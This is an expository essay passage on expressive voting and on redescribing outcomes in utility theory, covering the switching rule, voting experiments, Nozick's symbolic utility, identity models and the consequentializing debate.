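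Game theorists point out that the probability of a vote being pivotal depends on what everyone else does. If nobody else voted, one vote would decide the election, so the theory predicts that some people will vote. Its predictions are reasonably accurate for small groups, but in laboratory elections more people vote in the larger groups than it predicts.

Voters may also care about people other than themselves. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), has a short proof that in a simple election that isn't a foregone conclusion, the chance that one vote decides the result can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. A larger electorate lowers that chance but raises the number of people who stand to gain, and the two effects roughly cancel. If the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, a 1-in-60-million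 chance of electing him is worth $500 to the country. Liron and Enoch (2023) dispute arguments of this kind in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*. But if Ord is even roughly right, voting is not in itself a sign of an expressive motive.

The expressive answer to the puzzle is that people get something from voting itself. James Buchanan seems to have been the first economist to suggest this, in 1954, and Tullock took it up in 1971. The best-known version is in Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky's 1993 book *Democracy and Decision*. In their account, voting for a cause gives the voter some satisfaction, E, whatever the result, and E is the same in a village election as in a national one.

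Critics have called this ad hoc, because a theorist can explain any level of turnout by adding a taste for voting whenever more people vote than the theory predicts. Brennan and Lomasky's version is less open to this criticism because it predicts when voters will change sides, based on how the expressive benefit E compares with the loss they can expect from voting that way.

### The switching rule

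Tullock imagined a man who can give $100 to charity, or vote on a proposal to tax everyone $100 and give the money to the same charity. Giving costs him $100 for certain, while a yes vote costs him $100 only if it decides the result. People who would never give the money individually might therefore vote for the tax by a large majority.

Suppose the policy would leave a voter worse off by B if it passed. Let p be the probability that her vote decides the result, and q the probability that the policy passes however she votes.

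Value of voting yes = E − (q + p) × B

Value of voting no = −q × B

The difference is E − p × B, so she votes yes when E is greater than p × B. The probability that the policy passes without her vote does not appear in this difference.

Suppose the voter who likes to support help for the poor would pay $1,000 if the tax on the ballot passed, and voting for it gives her as much satisfaction as $12 would. She is indifferent when p, the probability that her vote decides the result, is 1.2%, because p × $1,000 then equals $12. On a committee where p is 10%, a yes vote has an expected cost of $100, so she votes no. In a town where p is 0.1%, the expected cost is $1, so she votes yes.

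If a million people shared her tastes, all of them would vote yes and the tax would pass. Each would lose $1,000 and gain $12 of satisfaction, although each would have rejected the tax if deciding alone. *Moral Bias in Large Elections* (Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni, 2006) calls this a moral bias, because the outcome favours the option voters consider ethical over the one they would choose if deciding alone.

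Their model also gives a way to tell the expressive voter from others, because only she changes sides as her vote becomes less likely to matter. A selfish voter, whose E is zero, votes no at every value of p, while an altruist who cares more about the poor family's gain than her own loss always votes yes. As their votes become less likely to matter, both have less reason to turn out but no reason to change sides.

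Adding a cost of voting creates a range of p in which the $12 voter stays at home. Suppose a trip to the polls costs her $8, and a coin toss settles the result if she stays away when her vote would have been decisive. Voting then changes the tax's chance of passing by p/2. When p is above 1.6%, protecting her $1,000 is worth the trip, and she votes no. When p is below 0.8%, the $12 of satisfaction covers both the trip and the small risk to her money, and she votes yes. When p is between 0.8% and 1.6%, she stays at home. Selfish voters and altruists also drop out as the electorate grows, so voters in a very large election should mostly be people who value the act of voting.

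### Expected utility with the vote included

If the only outcomes are the tax passing or failing, the $12 voter seems to contradict herself. A yes vote always makes passing more likely, so her yes when p is 0.1% implies that she wants the tax to pass, and her no when p is 10% implies that she wants it to fail. No pair of utilities fits both choices. Her choices break the independence axiom because the two ballots lead to the same result unless her vote is decisive, and how likely that is should not affect which ballot she prefers.

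The contradiction disappears if an outcome includes how she voted. There are then four outcomes, with these utilities (counting each dollar as one unit):

| | Tax fails | Tax passes |
|---|---|---|
| She votes yes | 12 | −988 |
| She votes no | 0 | −1,000 |

Suppose the tax has a 50% chance of passing without her help. With p at 0.1%, voting yes has an average utility of −489 and voting no has −500. With p at 10%, the averages are −588 and −500. She votes yes in the first case and no in the second, so she maximises expected utility and satisfies all four axioms. Her choices no longer violate independence because the outcomes now include whether she voted for the poor, which differs between the ballots even when her vote is not decisive.

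This voter is much easier to accommodate than the landowner because she abandons her principle once the expected cost passes $12.

Adding a value for the act of voting can explain almost any inconsistency, so the explanation might still seem ad hoc. *Voting Expressively* (Borah, 2019) addresses this objection by deriving expressive voting from a theory of how people judge risks to others when they want to see their own choices as moral. A simpler safeguard is to hold E, the value of the act, fixed while p, the chance that a vote decides the result, changes. The theory then predicts that people will vote more generously as their votes matter less, which an experiment can disprove.

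### Votes on charity

*Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting* (Tyran and Wagner, 2016) reviews nine experiments that test this prediction. The earliest, by John Carter and Stephen Guerette in 1992, had participants make individual decisions about donating part of $2 and found no clear support for the prediction.

In 1996 Alastair Fischer published a study of 82 students in a large class. One student, drawn at random, would receive 200 Australian dollars, either to keep or to give to charity. All 82 chose in advance under eight rules, four of which involved public voting. Under one of the private rules, the winner's own choice decided where the money went. Under another, the class decided by majority, and Fischer put the chance that a single vote would change the result at about 1%. Under a third, only the other students' votes counted, so a student could not affect what happened to his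 money.

Students were not significantly more generous when their votes could not have any effect. The difference was significant among the 20 who varied their choices, but the other 62 made the same choice under all eight rules. The test was also narrow, because each student had a 1-in-82 chance of winning before the draw, so even a binding promise to donate had an expected cost of only about $2.40. By the switching rule, only students whose E was below that amount had any reason to change their vote.

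In a 2004 experiment, Jean-Robert Tyran gave 220 people about $10 each and had them vote, in groups of 10 or 30, on donating the money. In one version, everybody's money went to charity if enough people voted yes. In the other, only those who had voted yes had to pay. Tyran varied the share of yes votes needed from 1% to 99% and asked people how they expected the others to vote. In the first version, someone who expected a lopsided result could vote yes almost for free, because their vote was unlikely to change whether they had to pay. The theory therefore predicts that such people would be the most likely to vote yes. Tyran found no such pattern. Instead, people were more likely to vote yes the more support they expected from others.

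Tyran called this bandwagon voting, a wish to be on the winning side. Causation might also run the other way, because people who had already decided to vote yes might assume that others would too. Ivo Bischoff and Henrik Egbert reduced this problem in 2013 by telling participants how earlier groups had voted. Across eight referendums, the 418 participants gave more support to charities they thought important and to charities that were popular with others. They also supported donations in general more when they believed their own vote was less likely to decide the result. All three motives seem to have affected votes, though Bischoff and Egbert did not measure which was strongest.

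### Votes on sharing money

In an ordinary election, the experimenter cannot set the pivot probability because it depends on how others vote. So in an experiment published in 2009, Feddersen and colleagues let one randomly chosen ballot decide for the whole group. With ten eligible voters, each has exactly a 10% chance of deciding.

The 104 participants took part in groups of 4 to 24. Only people who would earn more from the selfish option could vote. The fair option gave the group more money in total and shared it more equally. Voting for either option cost a small fee, and abstaining was free. As the pivot probability fell from 100% to 9%, selfish votes became less common and fair votes became more common, though fair votes rose by less than selfish votes fell because some people abstained instead. This is the clearest support for the switching rule, although fewer than half of the people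 who voted chose the fair option.

Shayo and Harel (2012), in *Non-consequentialist voting*, tested much smaller probabilities. Their 360 participants formed groups of six to divide $50. Four members of each group had money at stake, and two were observers who could vote but had nothing to gain. Among those with money at stake, 29% voted for an equal split when their chance of deciding the outcome was 24%, compared with 40% when it was 0.01%. The change was in the predicted direction but only weakly significant. Observers voted for the equal split at least 75% of the time, and the odds made no difference.

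The design included a third option to catch mistakes. When a vote hardly matters, a selfish person has little reason to read the options carefully, and a careless vote for the equal split looks like a principled one. The third option paid the deciding voter the same amount but left the other three members with less, so no one had a good reason to choose it. If carelessness had caused the extra votes for equality, this option should have gained votes too. Shayo and Harel conclude that at least 12.5% of their participants cared how they voted, apart from the result.

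When a vote had a 0.01% chance of deciding how to divide $50, voting for equality cost less than half a cent on average, yet about 60% of people with money at stake didn't do it. For them, E was either close to zero or attached to something other than an equal split.

Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad found even less sign of switching in 2014. They gave 459 people $5, $10 or $15 each and asked groups of nine whether to keep those amounts or equalise them. Some groups used majority voting, and others left the choice to one random member while the rest said what they would have done. Overall, 49% of choices were for equalising. The chance of deciding the outcome made no difference to how any group of voters chose, so money influenced people just as much when their choice was hypothetical. People with more egalitarian politics were somewhat more likely to favour equalising. If ideology worked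 through expression, this link should have been stronger when votes were less likely to decide the outcome, but it was not.

Two smaller tests relied on people's beliefs about their own influence. Tyran and Rupert Sausgruber set up committees of five in which two rich members could vote to give money to a poor one. Rich members who thought their vote would be decisive were no less generous than the others. A later study with Wolfgang Höchtl found a difference in the predicted direction, but it was not statistically significant.

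### Why the experiments disagree

Tyran and Wagner count two experiments as clearly supportive, three as weakly supportive and four as unsupportive, and call the evidence mixed. That seems fair, although Tyran co-wrote three of the nine. Counting this way also treats a failure to find an effect as evidence that there is none, which is risky when most people never switch and many of the samples are small.

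Some of the disagreement may come from responsibility. When one random ballot decides the result, the person who cast it is wholly responsible, which may push people towards the fair option. In a majority vote, everyone shares the blame. As a group grows, voting for the fair option is less likely to reduce the voter's own payoff, but voting for the selfish one may also feel less shameful. These two effects could cancel out, so an experimenter who varied only group size would find no change in how people vote.

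*Beliefs and voting decisions* (2008) also reports an experiment in which participants estimated the chance that their vote would be decisive, and many kept greatly overestimating it even with experience. The switching rule applies to the probability a voter believes, not the true one. If the $12 voter believes that p is 2% when it is really 0.1%, she will vote no, and a researcher who knows only the true figure will conclude that she has no expressive motive.

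Morton and Tyran (2012), in *Ethical versus Selfish Motivations and Turnout in Small and Large Electorates*, addressed several of these problems. They recruited non-students, ran elections with between 6 and 600 voters, and included a version with no ethical option to measure mistakes. Between 9% and 15% of people who stood to gain more from another option voted for the ethical one, and this share did not rise with the size of the electorate. A similar share (10–15%) of people in the minority who would have earned more from the ethical option voted for the majority's favourite instead, which offset much of the benefit to the ethical side.

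The flat trend is limited evidence against the switching rule, because voting for the ethical option put only 4 Danish kroner (about 80 cents) at risk. Under the rule, anyone whose E was above 80 cents would have voted ethically in every election, however small. The experiment could therefore detect switching only among people with a weaker motive, and there was no sign of it.

Later experiments have produced mixed results. Wiese and Jong-A-Pin (2016), in *Expressive Voting and Political Ideology in a Laboratory Democracy*, noted that earlier researchers had decided for their participants which option was moral. They offered a choice between an equal distribution and an unequal one with more money overall, expecting left-wing voters to consider the first moral and right-wing voters the second. Left-wing voters behaved expressively as the electorate grew, but right-wing voters did not. *Counting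 on my vote not counting* provides stronger support for expressive voting. Larger committees and stricter voting rules, which both make a single vote less likely to be decisive, increased support for a charitable proposal.

### Evidence from real elections

People in France's overseas territories have sometimes voted in presidential elections after exit polls from the mainland had already revealed the winner. A 2015 study by Rebecca Morton and colleagues estimated that this news reduced turnout in the territories by about 11%. Many people still voted, even though they had effectively no chance of changing the result. They may have done so out of duty or habit, or to show which side they supported.

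French run-offs provide evidence about whom people vote for, as well as whether they vote. The top two candidates in the first round advance to the second, and a third joins them if she won the votes of more than 12.5% of registered citizens. *Expressive Voting and Its Cost* (Pons and Tricaud, 2017) compares districts where the third candidate only just qualified with districts where she only just failed to. These districts should be alike in other respects, so differences between them in the second round show the effect of her presence. The data cover 7,257 parliamentary and local races between 1978 and 2015, according to a supplement by Pons and Tricaud.

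With a third candidate on the ballot, the share of registered citizens who voted for a candidate rose by 7.2 percentage points. Half of this increase came from higher turnout and half from fewer blank or spoiled ballots. The top two candidates together lost 6 points. Between 45% and 73% of the third candidate's votes therefore came from "switchers", who would otherwise have voted for one of the top two.

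Most voters who switched to the third candidate took their votes from whichever of the other two was closer to their own views, and they did so just as much when the first round had shown that their favourite had little chance. Pons and Tricaud looked at three-candidate races in which the third candidate stood to the left or right of both rivals. In 19.2% of these races, her presence caused the candidate that switchers liked least to win. The candidate who lost as a result would have beaten either of the others in a two-way contest.

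These voters suffered a real loss as a group, which no laboratory can match. But each voter had only a tiny chance of changing the result, so the finding fits the switching rule's prediction without testing the part about p. Some of the voters may also have been looking ahead, hoping that a good showing would help their party next time. Pons and Tricaud do not attribute the whole finding to expression. Their model also includes "naive" strategic voters, who are willing to join an effort to elect their second choice but underestimate how many others will refuse.

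Letsa's *Expressive Voting in Autocracies* argues from a survey in Cameroon that expressive reasons lead people to vote even under an autocracy. But the reasons she lists include a wish to improve the democratic process, which sounds like a hope of changing something. In a Swedish survey that Tyran and Wagner discuss, most people gave several reasons for voting as they did, including self-interest, social norms and a desire to express an opinion. Moral conviction need not be expressive. Tyran and Wagner also cite survey experiments by Baron in which even people who voted on protected values did not seem to be voting expressively.

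### Policy against identity

The $12 voter might be affirming a cause, or affirming herself as the kind of person who supports it. Mechtenberg, Perino and colleagues (2024), in *Self-signaling in voting*, tried to influence the second motive before a Swiss referendum on animal welfare by sending voters a message about scientific evidence that "good-hearted people tend to be good to animals". Voters who received it agreed more with the arguments for the proposal and more often reported having voted for it, presumably because the message had made a yes vote better evidence of a good heart. However, the study relied on voters' own reports of how they voted, and the message could have made people more eager to say they had voted yes.

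Voting for a candidate from one's own group can look expressive even when it partly reflects an expectation that the candidate will favour that group in office. Duell and Valasek (2018), in *Social Polarization and Partisan Voting in Representative Democracies*, separated this expectation from group loyalty in a laboratory election by varying how far the groups' interests differed. When everyone wanted the same policy, voters had nothing material to gain from supporting a less able candidate from their own group, and only 14% did so when the gap in ability was large. When the groups wanted opposite policies and the gap was small, 61% did. Duell and Valasek attribute up to 55% of in-group voting to expectations about what the winner would do.

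Jenke and Huettel (2020), in *Voter Preferences Reflect a Competition Between Policy and Identity*, put both considerations into one formula:

U = δ × policy match + (1 − δ) × identity gain

U is a voter's utility from voting for a candidate. Policy match measures how close the candidate's positions are to the voter's on the issues she cares about. Identity gain measures how much voting for the candidate would strengthen her sense of belonging to the groups she feels close to. The parameter δ, between zero and one, sets the relative weight of policy match and identity gain.

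Suppose one candidate scores 0.8 on policy and 0.1 on identity, and another scores 0.3 and 0.6. The voter puts weight δ on policy and the rest on identity. The first candidate wins by 0.59 to 0.39 when δ is 0.7, the second wins by 0.51 to 0.31 when δ is 0.3, and the voter's choice switches at 0.5. Under the switching rule, B outweighs E when a vote is likely enough to affect the result. Here the pivot probability has no effect, and the balance between policy and identity depends on what the voter has in mind when she chooses.

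Jenke and Huettel surveyed 852 people just before the 2016 presidential election and 608 before the 2018 Senate elections. Participants rated their warmth towards their preferred candidate from 0 to 100. They also rated their own and the candidate's positions on the issues most important to them, and said whether voting for the candidate would make them feel more or less like members of their groups. Among people who said voting would make no difference to this feeling, a one-standard-deviation improvement in policy match was associated with about 15 more points of warmth. Among those who expected voting to strengthen the feeling most, the effect of policy match was not distinguishable from zero.

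Jenke and Huettel call this very strong evidence that identity and policy compete. The pattern appeared in both elections, but the statistical support for competition was modest. Adding competition to the analysis left the share of variation explained essentially unchanged, at 28% in 2016 and 35% in 2018. The rating scale may also have contributed to the pattern, because a voter who already gives her candidate 95 out of 100 for reasons of identity can add at most five points for policy. People who like a candidate may also exaggerate how well his positions match their own. They may sincerely believe in the match they report, since Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports evidence that partisans' differing views of the economy may be sincere.

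The formula also does not explain why δ differs between people or from one week to the next. For any fixed δ, it is an ordinary utility function that adds the two considerations together. Policy loses its influence only if δ falls when identity becomes important. Jenke and Huettel think campaigns can cause this by reminding voters who they are. A voter whose δ fell from 0.7 to 0.3 during a campaign would change candidates without changing her mind about any policy, and a learner with only her ballots could easily attribute the change to new views on tax.

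## Putting acts, identities and self-image into a utility function

The $12 voter contradicts herself only if the list of outcomes omits how she voted. Including her vote in the outcome removes the contradiction. Redescription extends this fix to other choices by counting facts about the act, the agent or the agent's self-image as part of the outcome, so that a utility function fits the choice.

The procedure is to find what the person responds to, write it into the outcome, and let utility range over the longer descriptions. Suppose the tobacco firm offers the engineer $90,000 and his next-best offer is $70,000. If an outcome is just a salary, his refusal means that he prefers less money to more, which his other choices contradict. If an outcome is a salary plus the kind of firm that pays it, the contradiction goes away. In thousands of dollars, his utility might be

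U = salary − t × T

where T is 1 for a tobacco firm and 0 for any other. His refusal implies that t, the amount he would give up to stay out of the industry, is at least 20.

### The act itself

The simplest addition is a fixed value for performing an act:

U(act) = expected utility of the results + E(act)

This is the expressive voter's formula, with E added equally to every outcome of the act.

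The philosopher Robert Nozick gave an account of where such a value comes from in his 1991 lectures, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*. In ordinary decision theory, an act gets its utility from the results it may cause. Nozick proposed that it can also get "symbolic utility" from what it stands for. Refusing the tobacco job might stand for being on the side of public health, and if the engineer values that highly, some of the value passes back to the refusal. One sign of symbolic utility is that people keep doing something despite strong evidence that it doesn't have the effect they claim. Nozick suggested that some drug enforcement might be an example, and that a reformer who wanted to end a harmful policy of this kind might have to offer an equally good symbol in its place.

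Symbolic utility would also explain why offering money made absolutist settlers angrier in the experiments by Ginges and colleagues. The money improves the deal materially, but it may change what accepting the deal stands for, from making peace to selling the land.

Nozick did not simply add symbolic utility to the value of each outcome. He made it a separate term in what he called the decision value of an act A:

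DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

CEU is the expected utility of what A would cause. EEU is the expected utility of what A is evidence for, whether or not A causes it. Nozick mentions the Calvinists, who saw signs that God had chosen them, though those signs could not have caused God's choice. SU is symbolic utility. The three Ws are the weights a person gives to CEU, EEU and SU.

Symbolic utility needs its own term because it does not shrink in proportion to probability. Suppose a career free of tobacco has a symbolic utility of 10 for the engineer, and a conglomerate offers him a post with a 10% chance of assignment to its cigarette division. In an expected-utility calculation, the post would have a symbolic utility of 9. But accepting that risk may not symbolise a principled career at all, in which case the post's symbolic utility is zero. Nozick thought such effects might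 explain some choices that break the standard axioms, including those in Allais's paradox, because certainty can itself have symbolic value.

*Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility* (2008) concludes that decision value should replace expected utility as the central idea of decision theory, though expected utility is a good enough approximation when nothing symbolic is at stake. The formula for decision value makes testable predictions if its weights are fixed. But Nozick allowed the weights to vary between kinds of decision and had no theory of what sets them, so the formula can fit many choices after the fact.

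### Who acts, and when

Moral philosophers have worked out redescription in most detail, under the name "consequentializing". Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. To consequentialize a rival theory, such as one with a rule against breaking promises, is to find a ranking of outcomes on which the acts with the best outcomes are exactly those that are right under that theory. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) quotes the philosopher James Dreier's recipe, which is to take the features of an action that the theory treats as relevant and "build them into the consequences".

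The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates the main difficulty with a man called Abe, who can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. Most people think he should keep it. Yet if broken promises are simply bad, two are worse than one, and he should break it. The usual solution is to let Abe's ranking give extra weight to his own conduct:

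U = −(w × promises Abe breaks + promises others break)

| | Broken by Abe | Broken by others | U if w = 1 | U if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abe keeps his promise | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Abe breaks his promise | 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |

Abe does better by breaking his promise when w is 1 and by keeping it when w is 3. The encyclopedia justifies the extra weight on the grounds that Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises. A bystander has no such responsibility and may rank the two outcomes the other way round.

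Ritov and Baron's dam question measures something close to w. A participant who would sacrifice five downstream species to save 20, but would not sacrifice six, treats each extinction he causes as between 3.3 and 4 times as bad as one he allows.

The weight may also have to depend on time. Some people think it wrong to tell a lie today even to prevent themselves from telling several next year. As Schroeder points out in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, a ranking that fits this view must treat a lie now as many times worse than a future lie by the same person. He adds that some people will find this ranking hard to believe, even if they accept the rule behind it.

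Any finite w also implies that Abe would break his own promise if doing so prevented enough other people from breaking theirs. With w at 3, four people would be enough. If no number would be enough, either w has to be infinite or the ranking has to compare his own promises first and use other people's only to break ties.

### What else was on offer

The economist Amartya Sen used the example of a polite dinner guest to show that a reasonable choice can depend on the menu. The guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. No pair of utilities for "apple" and "nothing" fits both choices. Economists usually assume that a person who picks something from a long menu will also pick it from a shorter one that still includes it. Sen argues in *The Formulation of Rational Choice* that menu-dependent behaviour like the guest's violates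 some commonly used consistency conditions.

The repair is to distinguish two outcomes that look alike on the plate:

u(an apple, with another left) > u(nothing) > u(the last apple)

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that preferences may also depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host leads her to the most comfortable chair, but not head for it herself. Sen concludes that such people can be maximisers, but the regularities economists expect of choices will need significant changes.

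The same treatment works for Allais's gambles. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing, but take the riskier option when both options are risky. Suppose a person's utility equals the dollars she receives, except that getting nothing is worse if she turned down a certain $2,400. The gamble in the first pair is worth 2,409 plus 1% of the utility of that worse outcome, so she takes the certain $2,400 if the outcome's utility is below −900. In the second pair neither option is certain, so she has no such regret and takes the riskier option, which has an expected utility of 825 compared with 816 for the other. Both choices now fit expected utility, but only if the regret is worth more than $900, and the choices themselves are the only evidence for that regret.

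Nozick thought that the available options could change what an act symbolises, as well as whether it is polite. He imagined two players who each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets 1,000. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, the cooperator gets nothing and the other gets 1,001. A player who cooperates always gets 1 less than he would have otherwise, whatever the other player does, so anyone who values being a cooperative person at more than 1 will cooperate. But giving up 1 symbolises cooperation only because it helps the other player, so choosing 1,000 from a machine that also offered 1,001 would symbolise nothing.

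Nozick also worried about a regress. If an act's value depends partly on the reasons for doing it, then counting that value as part of the outcome gives the person a new reason, which changes the act's value again. Economists often handle this kind of circularity by looking for an equilibrium, where the act's value and the beliefs it depends on are consistent.

### What the choice reveals about the chooser

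George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton brought identity into economics with *Economics and Identity* (2000). In their model, a person's utility depends on her own actions, on other people's actions and on her identity, or self-image, I:

U = U(own actions, others' actions, I)

I = I(own actions, others' actions; category, own traits, prescriptions)

A category is a social group such as "women" or "doctors", and its prescriptions are shared ideas about how members should look and behave. The engineer may see himself as someone who protects public health, a category whose prescriptions rule out working for a tobacco firm. If the job pays $20,000 more but the damage to his identity would be as bad for him as losing $30,000, he turns it down. Other people's actions also affect his utility, because a colleague who takes the job can threaten his sense of what people like him do. In Akerlof and Kranton's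 simplest version, a person in his position may punish the colleague to restore his own identity, even at some loss to himself.

The model captures more than a fixed value for the act would, because the same act can have a different value for a person in another category, or for the same person after the prescriptions change. But it takes the categories and prescriptions as given, so a researcher needs separate evidence of what they are.

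*Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011), by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, models people who care about what kind of person they are but cannot be sure of it. They remember what they did better than why they did it, so they infer their values from their past actions. This is called self-signalling, and it can make a person unwilling even to consider a trade.

To see how, suppose a landowner is either devoted to his forest, so that no offer would tempt him, or half-hearted, so that he would sell for enough. Today he knows which he is, but in later years he will remember only what he did. His utility is

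U = money + V × (later belief that he was devoted)

Let V be $500,000, and suppose 60% of landowners are devoted. If every owner refuses to hear the company's offer, refusing reveals nothing about which kind of owner he is. An owner who refuses will later put the chance that he was devoted at 60%, a belief worth $300,000 to him. If he listens, he will later conclude that he was half-hearted, because a devoted owner had no reason to listen. Listening therefore costs him $300,000, even if he doesn't sell. If a half-hearted owner expects to gain only $200,000 from hearing the offer, he refuses, just as a devoted owner would. If the expected gain is more than $500,000, all the half-hearted owners listen, and refusal becomes good evidence of devotion.

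An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would never refuse free information, because he could always listen and then say no. The landowner's refusal makes sense only if his outcomes include what he will later believe about himself. His refusal also fits the disapproval of hesitation that Tetlock and colleagues found, although in their experiment the disapproval came from other people.

The model complicates the expressive formula because the value of an act now depends on what people think it reveals, which can change while the act and its results stay the same. The message that Mechtenberg and colleagues sent to Swiss voters may have worked this way. A researcher who had measured E before the message and treated it as constant would have underestimated support for the proposal.

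Nozick noticed that a person can't easily aim at an act's effect on her self-image, even though that effect is a real consequence with real utility. If she gives to charity in order to think of herself as generous, and knows it, the gift is weaker evidence that she is generous. Bénabou and Tirole assume that people forget their motives, so the act can still serve as a signal of what they are like.

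### What no single ranking can fit

These successes might suggest that redescription can accommodate any pattern of choice. Brown proves that, on a demanding definition, it cannot. He imagines an agent choosing from a finite menu of possible worlds, each a complete description of how things might be. A moral theory picks out the right options on each menu. Brown counts the theory as consequentialist if exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds puts the right options at the top of every menu, whoever is choosing. He shows that this is possible only if the theory meets three conditions:

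- Agent neutrality: the right options on a menu do not depend on who is choosing.
- No dilemmas: every menu has at least one right option.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong on one menu, then y is wrong on every menu that includes x.

The proof that these conditions are enough starts by comparing options in pairs. Option y ranks at least as high as x if y is right when x and y are the only options. Because there are no dilemmas, at least one option in each pair is right, so the ranking is complete.

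Now suppose the ranking were not transitive, so that y is at least as good as x, and z is at least as good as y, but z is not at least as good as x. Then x is right and z is wrong when they are the only options, so by dominance z is also wrong on the menu of all three. If y were right on that menu, dominance would make z wrong when the only options are y and z, but z is right there because it is at least as good as y. So y is wrong on the menu of all three and, by the same reasoning, so is x. No option on that menu is then right, which contradicts the second condition. Dominance also ensures that the ranking gives the correct verdicts on larger menus, and agent neutrality ensures that the same ranking applies to every agent.

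Abe's rule about promises is not agent-neutral. Given a choice between a world in which only Abe breaks a promise and one in which only Bert does, Abe should choose the second and Bert the first. Each person could be given his own ranking, but Brown objects that many sets of rankings would then fit equally well, since no choice depends on how Abe's outcomes compare with Bert's, and he requires that exactly one set fit. This objection matters if the question is whether there is a single good that everyone should maximise, but it matters much less to someone modelling Abe alone, since ordinary utilities do not support comparisons between people either.

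Absolute prohibitions can break the second condition. If a landowner thinks destroying a forest is always wrong but has to destroy one of two, both choices are wrong, yet any ranking of the two puts at least one at the top. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Dreier considers theories with such dilemmas implausible. Martin Peterson suggests a cyclic ranking of three options, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that each is outranked by another. This correctly makes every option wrong, but it abandons transitivity, so a utility function cannot represent the ranking.

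Satisficing, or accepting whatever is good enough, fails dominance. Brown's example is a rule under which an option is right if it contains at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative.

| Well-being of the options | Lowest acceptable level | Right options |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 120 | 96 | 100, 120 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100, 80 |

On the first menu 100 is right and 80 is wrong, but on the second both are right. The choices of Sen's dinner guest violate the same condition, because taking an apple instead of nothing is wrong when there is one apple and acceptable when there are two.

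Brown's conclusion depends on how finely he distinguishes worlds. If taking the last apple and taking an apple when another is left count as different worlds, the guest no longer violates dominance, because the outcome she may choose is different from the one she may not. Brown acknowledges a similar way around agent neutrality. If people could choose only between worlds that were realistically open to them, two people's menus might never overlap, and the condition would rule nothing out. His theorem therefore limits what redescription can do with a fixed set of outcomes, but a modeller who can keep dividing outcomes will avoid much of that limit.

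### Same verdicts, different reasons

A consequentialized version of a moral theory may leave something out even if it gives all the same verdicts. Dreier disagrees, arguing that the two differ only in notation, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. In his view, people's idea of a good outcome has too little content of its own to differ from their idea of what to choose.

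Schroeder replies that theories also explain why acts are right. One person may keep a promise because it will do the most good, and another because breaking it would be disrespectful, even if they always agree on which promises to keep. He also argues that goodness can help determine what people should choose without being the only thing that does. He cites a view Nozick described, on which people should maximise the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being to do it. Putting both parts of this view on one scale hides the fact that happiness comes in degrees and allows trade-offs, whereas the constraint sorts acts into allowed and forbidden.

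The philosopher Douglas Portmore agrees with Schroeder that theories can reach the same verdicts but explain them differently, and he defends the consequentialist explanation. Critics say that because breaking his promise is wrong, Abe should prefer the outcome in which he keeps it. Portmore thinks that reasons for acting instead come from reasons for preferring one outcome to another. He can still say that respect for other people explains why Abe should have that preference. This position seems coherent, but whether it has the order of explanation right depends largely on intuitions that the two sides do not share.

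In *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, Hurley argues that even the verdicts do not always match. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a gangster who pays for his coffee, just as an honest customer would. On Hurley's reading, Aristotle and Kant also judge whether the gangster acted rightly, which depends on his reasons. If the outcome records only that he paid, the ranking leaves out this verdict. If it also records why he paid, the best outcome is that he did the right thing for the right reasons, which Hurley thinks repeats the original theory in other words.

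Portmore avoids the first problem by limiting his claim to the rightness of acts, whatever the agent's motive. Dreier could accept the second, since he already holds that the two versions are the same theory. But the gangster example shows why anyone predicting behavior should consider the agent's reasons. He might steal the money for the coffee, keep extra change the barista gave him by mistake, or leave without paying if he learned that the security camera was broken. A utility function fitted to his visits while the camera worked could describe those visits correctly and still mispredict what he would do next.

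### Finer descriptions, weaker predictions

The engineer's formula is useful because it has only one unknown. His refusal of $90,000 shows that t is at least 20. Suppose he later accepts $150,000 from another tobacco firm when his alternative is still $70,000, which would mean t is at most 80. The formula now predicts that he will refuse a tobacco firm's offer of $85,000 and accept one of $160,000, and either prediction could turn out to be wrong.

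If the outcome also included the name of the firm and the date of the offer, a utility function could fit every past choice. But an offer from a new firm would be a new outcome, and the earlier choices would not determine its utility. In the extreme case, a function that assigns 1 to whatever a person did and 0 to everything else merely copies her behaviour.

This freedom grows quickly when utilities can depend on the menu. A model of one person's choices among four options needs only four utilities if each option's utility is the same on every menu. If it can differ on each menu of two or more options, the model needs 28 and can fit any choices she makes. With ten options, the numbers are 10 and 5,110.

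Buchak (2009), a review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, discusses the same problem. If utility only summarizes a person's choices, it cannot restrict what she chooses in a new situation. But a model also predicts badly if it defines outcomes too coarsely. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the certain option is described as losing 400 lives, they tend to prefer the gamble. A model must treat the two descriptions as different outcomes to predict this reversal, but it then gives no grounds for calling the reversal a mistake.

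The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit: treat two outcomes as different only if the difference could make it rational to prefer one to the other. This would allow "the last apple" and probably rule out the wording of the disease problem. But as Buchak explains, it requires a prior view of which preferences are rational, which the utility function was supposed to help supply. A learner that applied Broome's rule would rely on somebody's judgement that politeness, unlike wording, is a reason to prefer one outcome to another.

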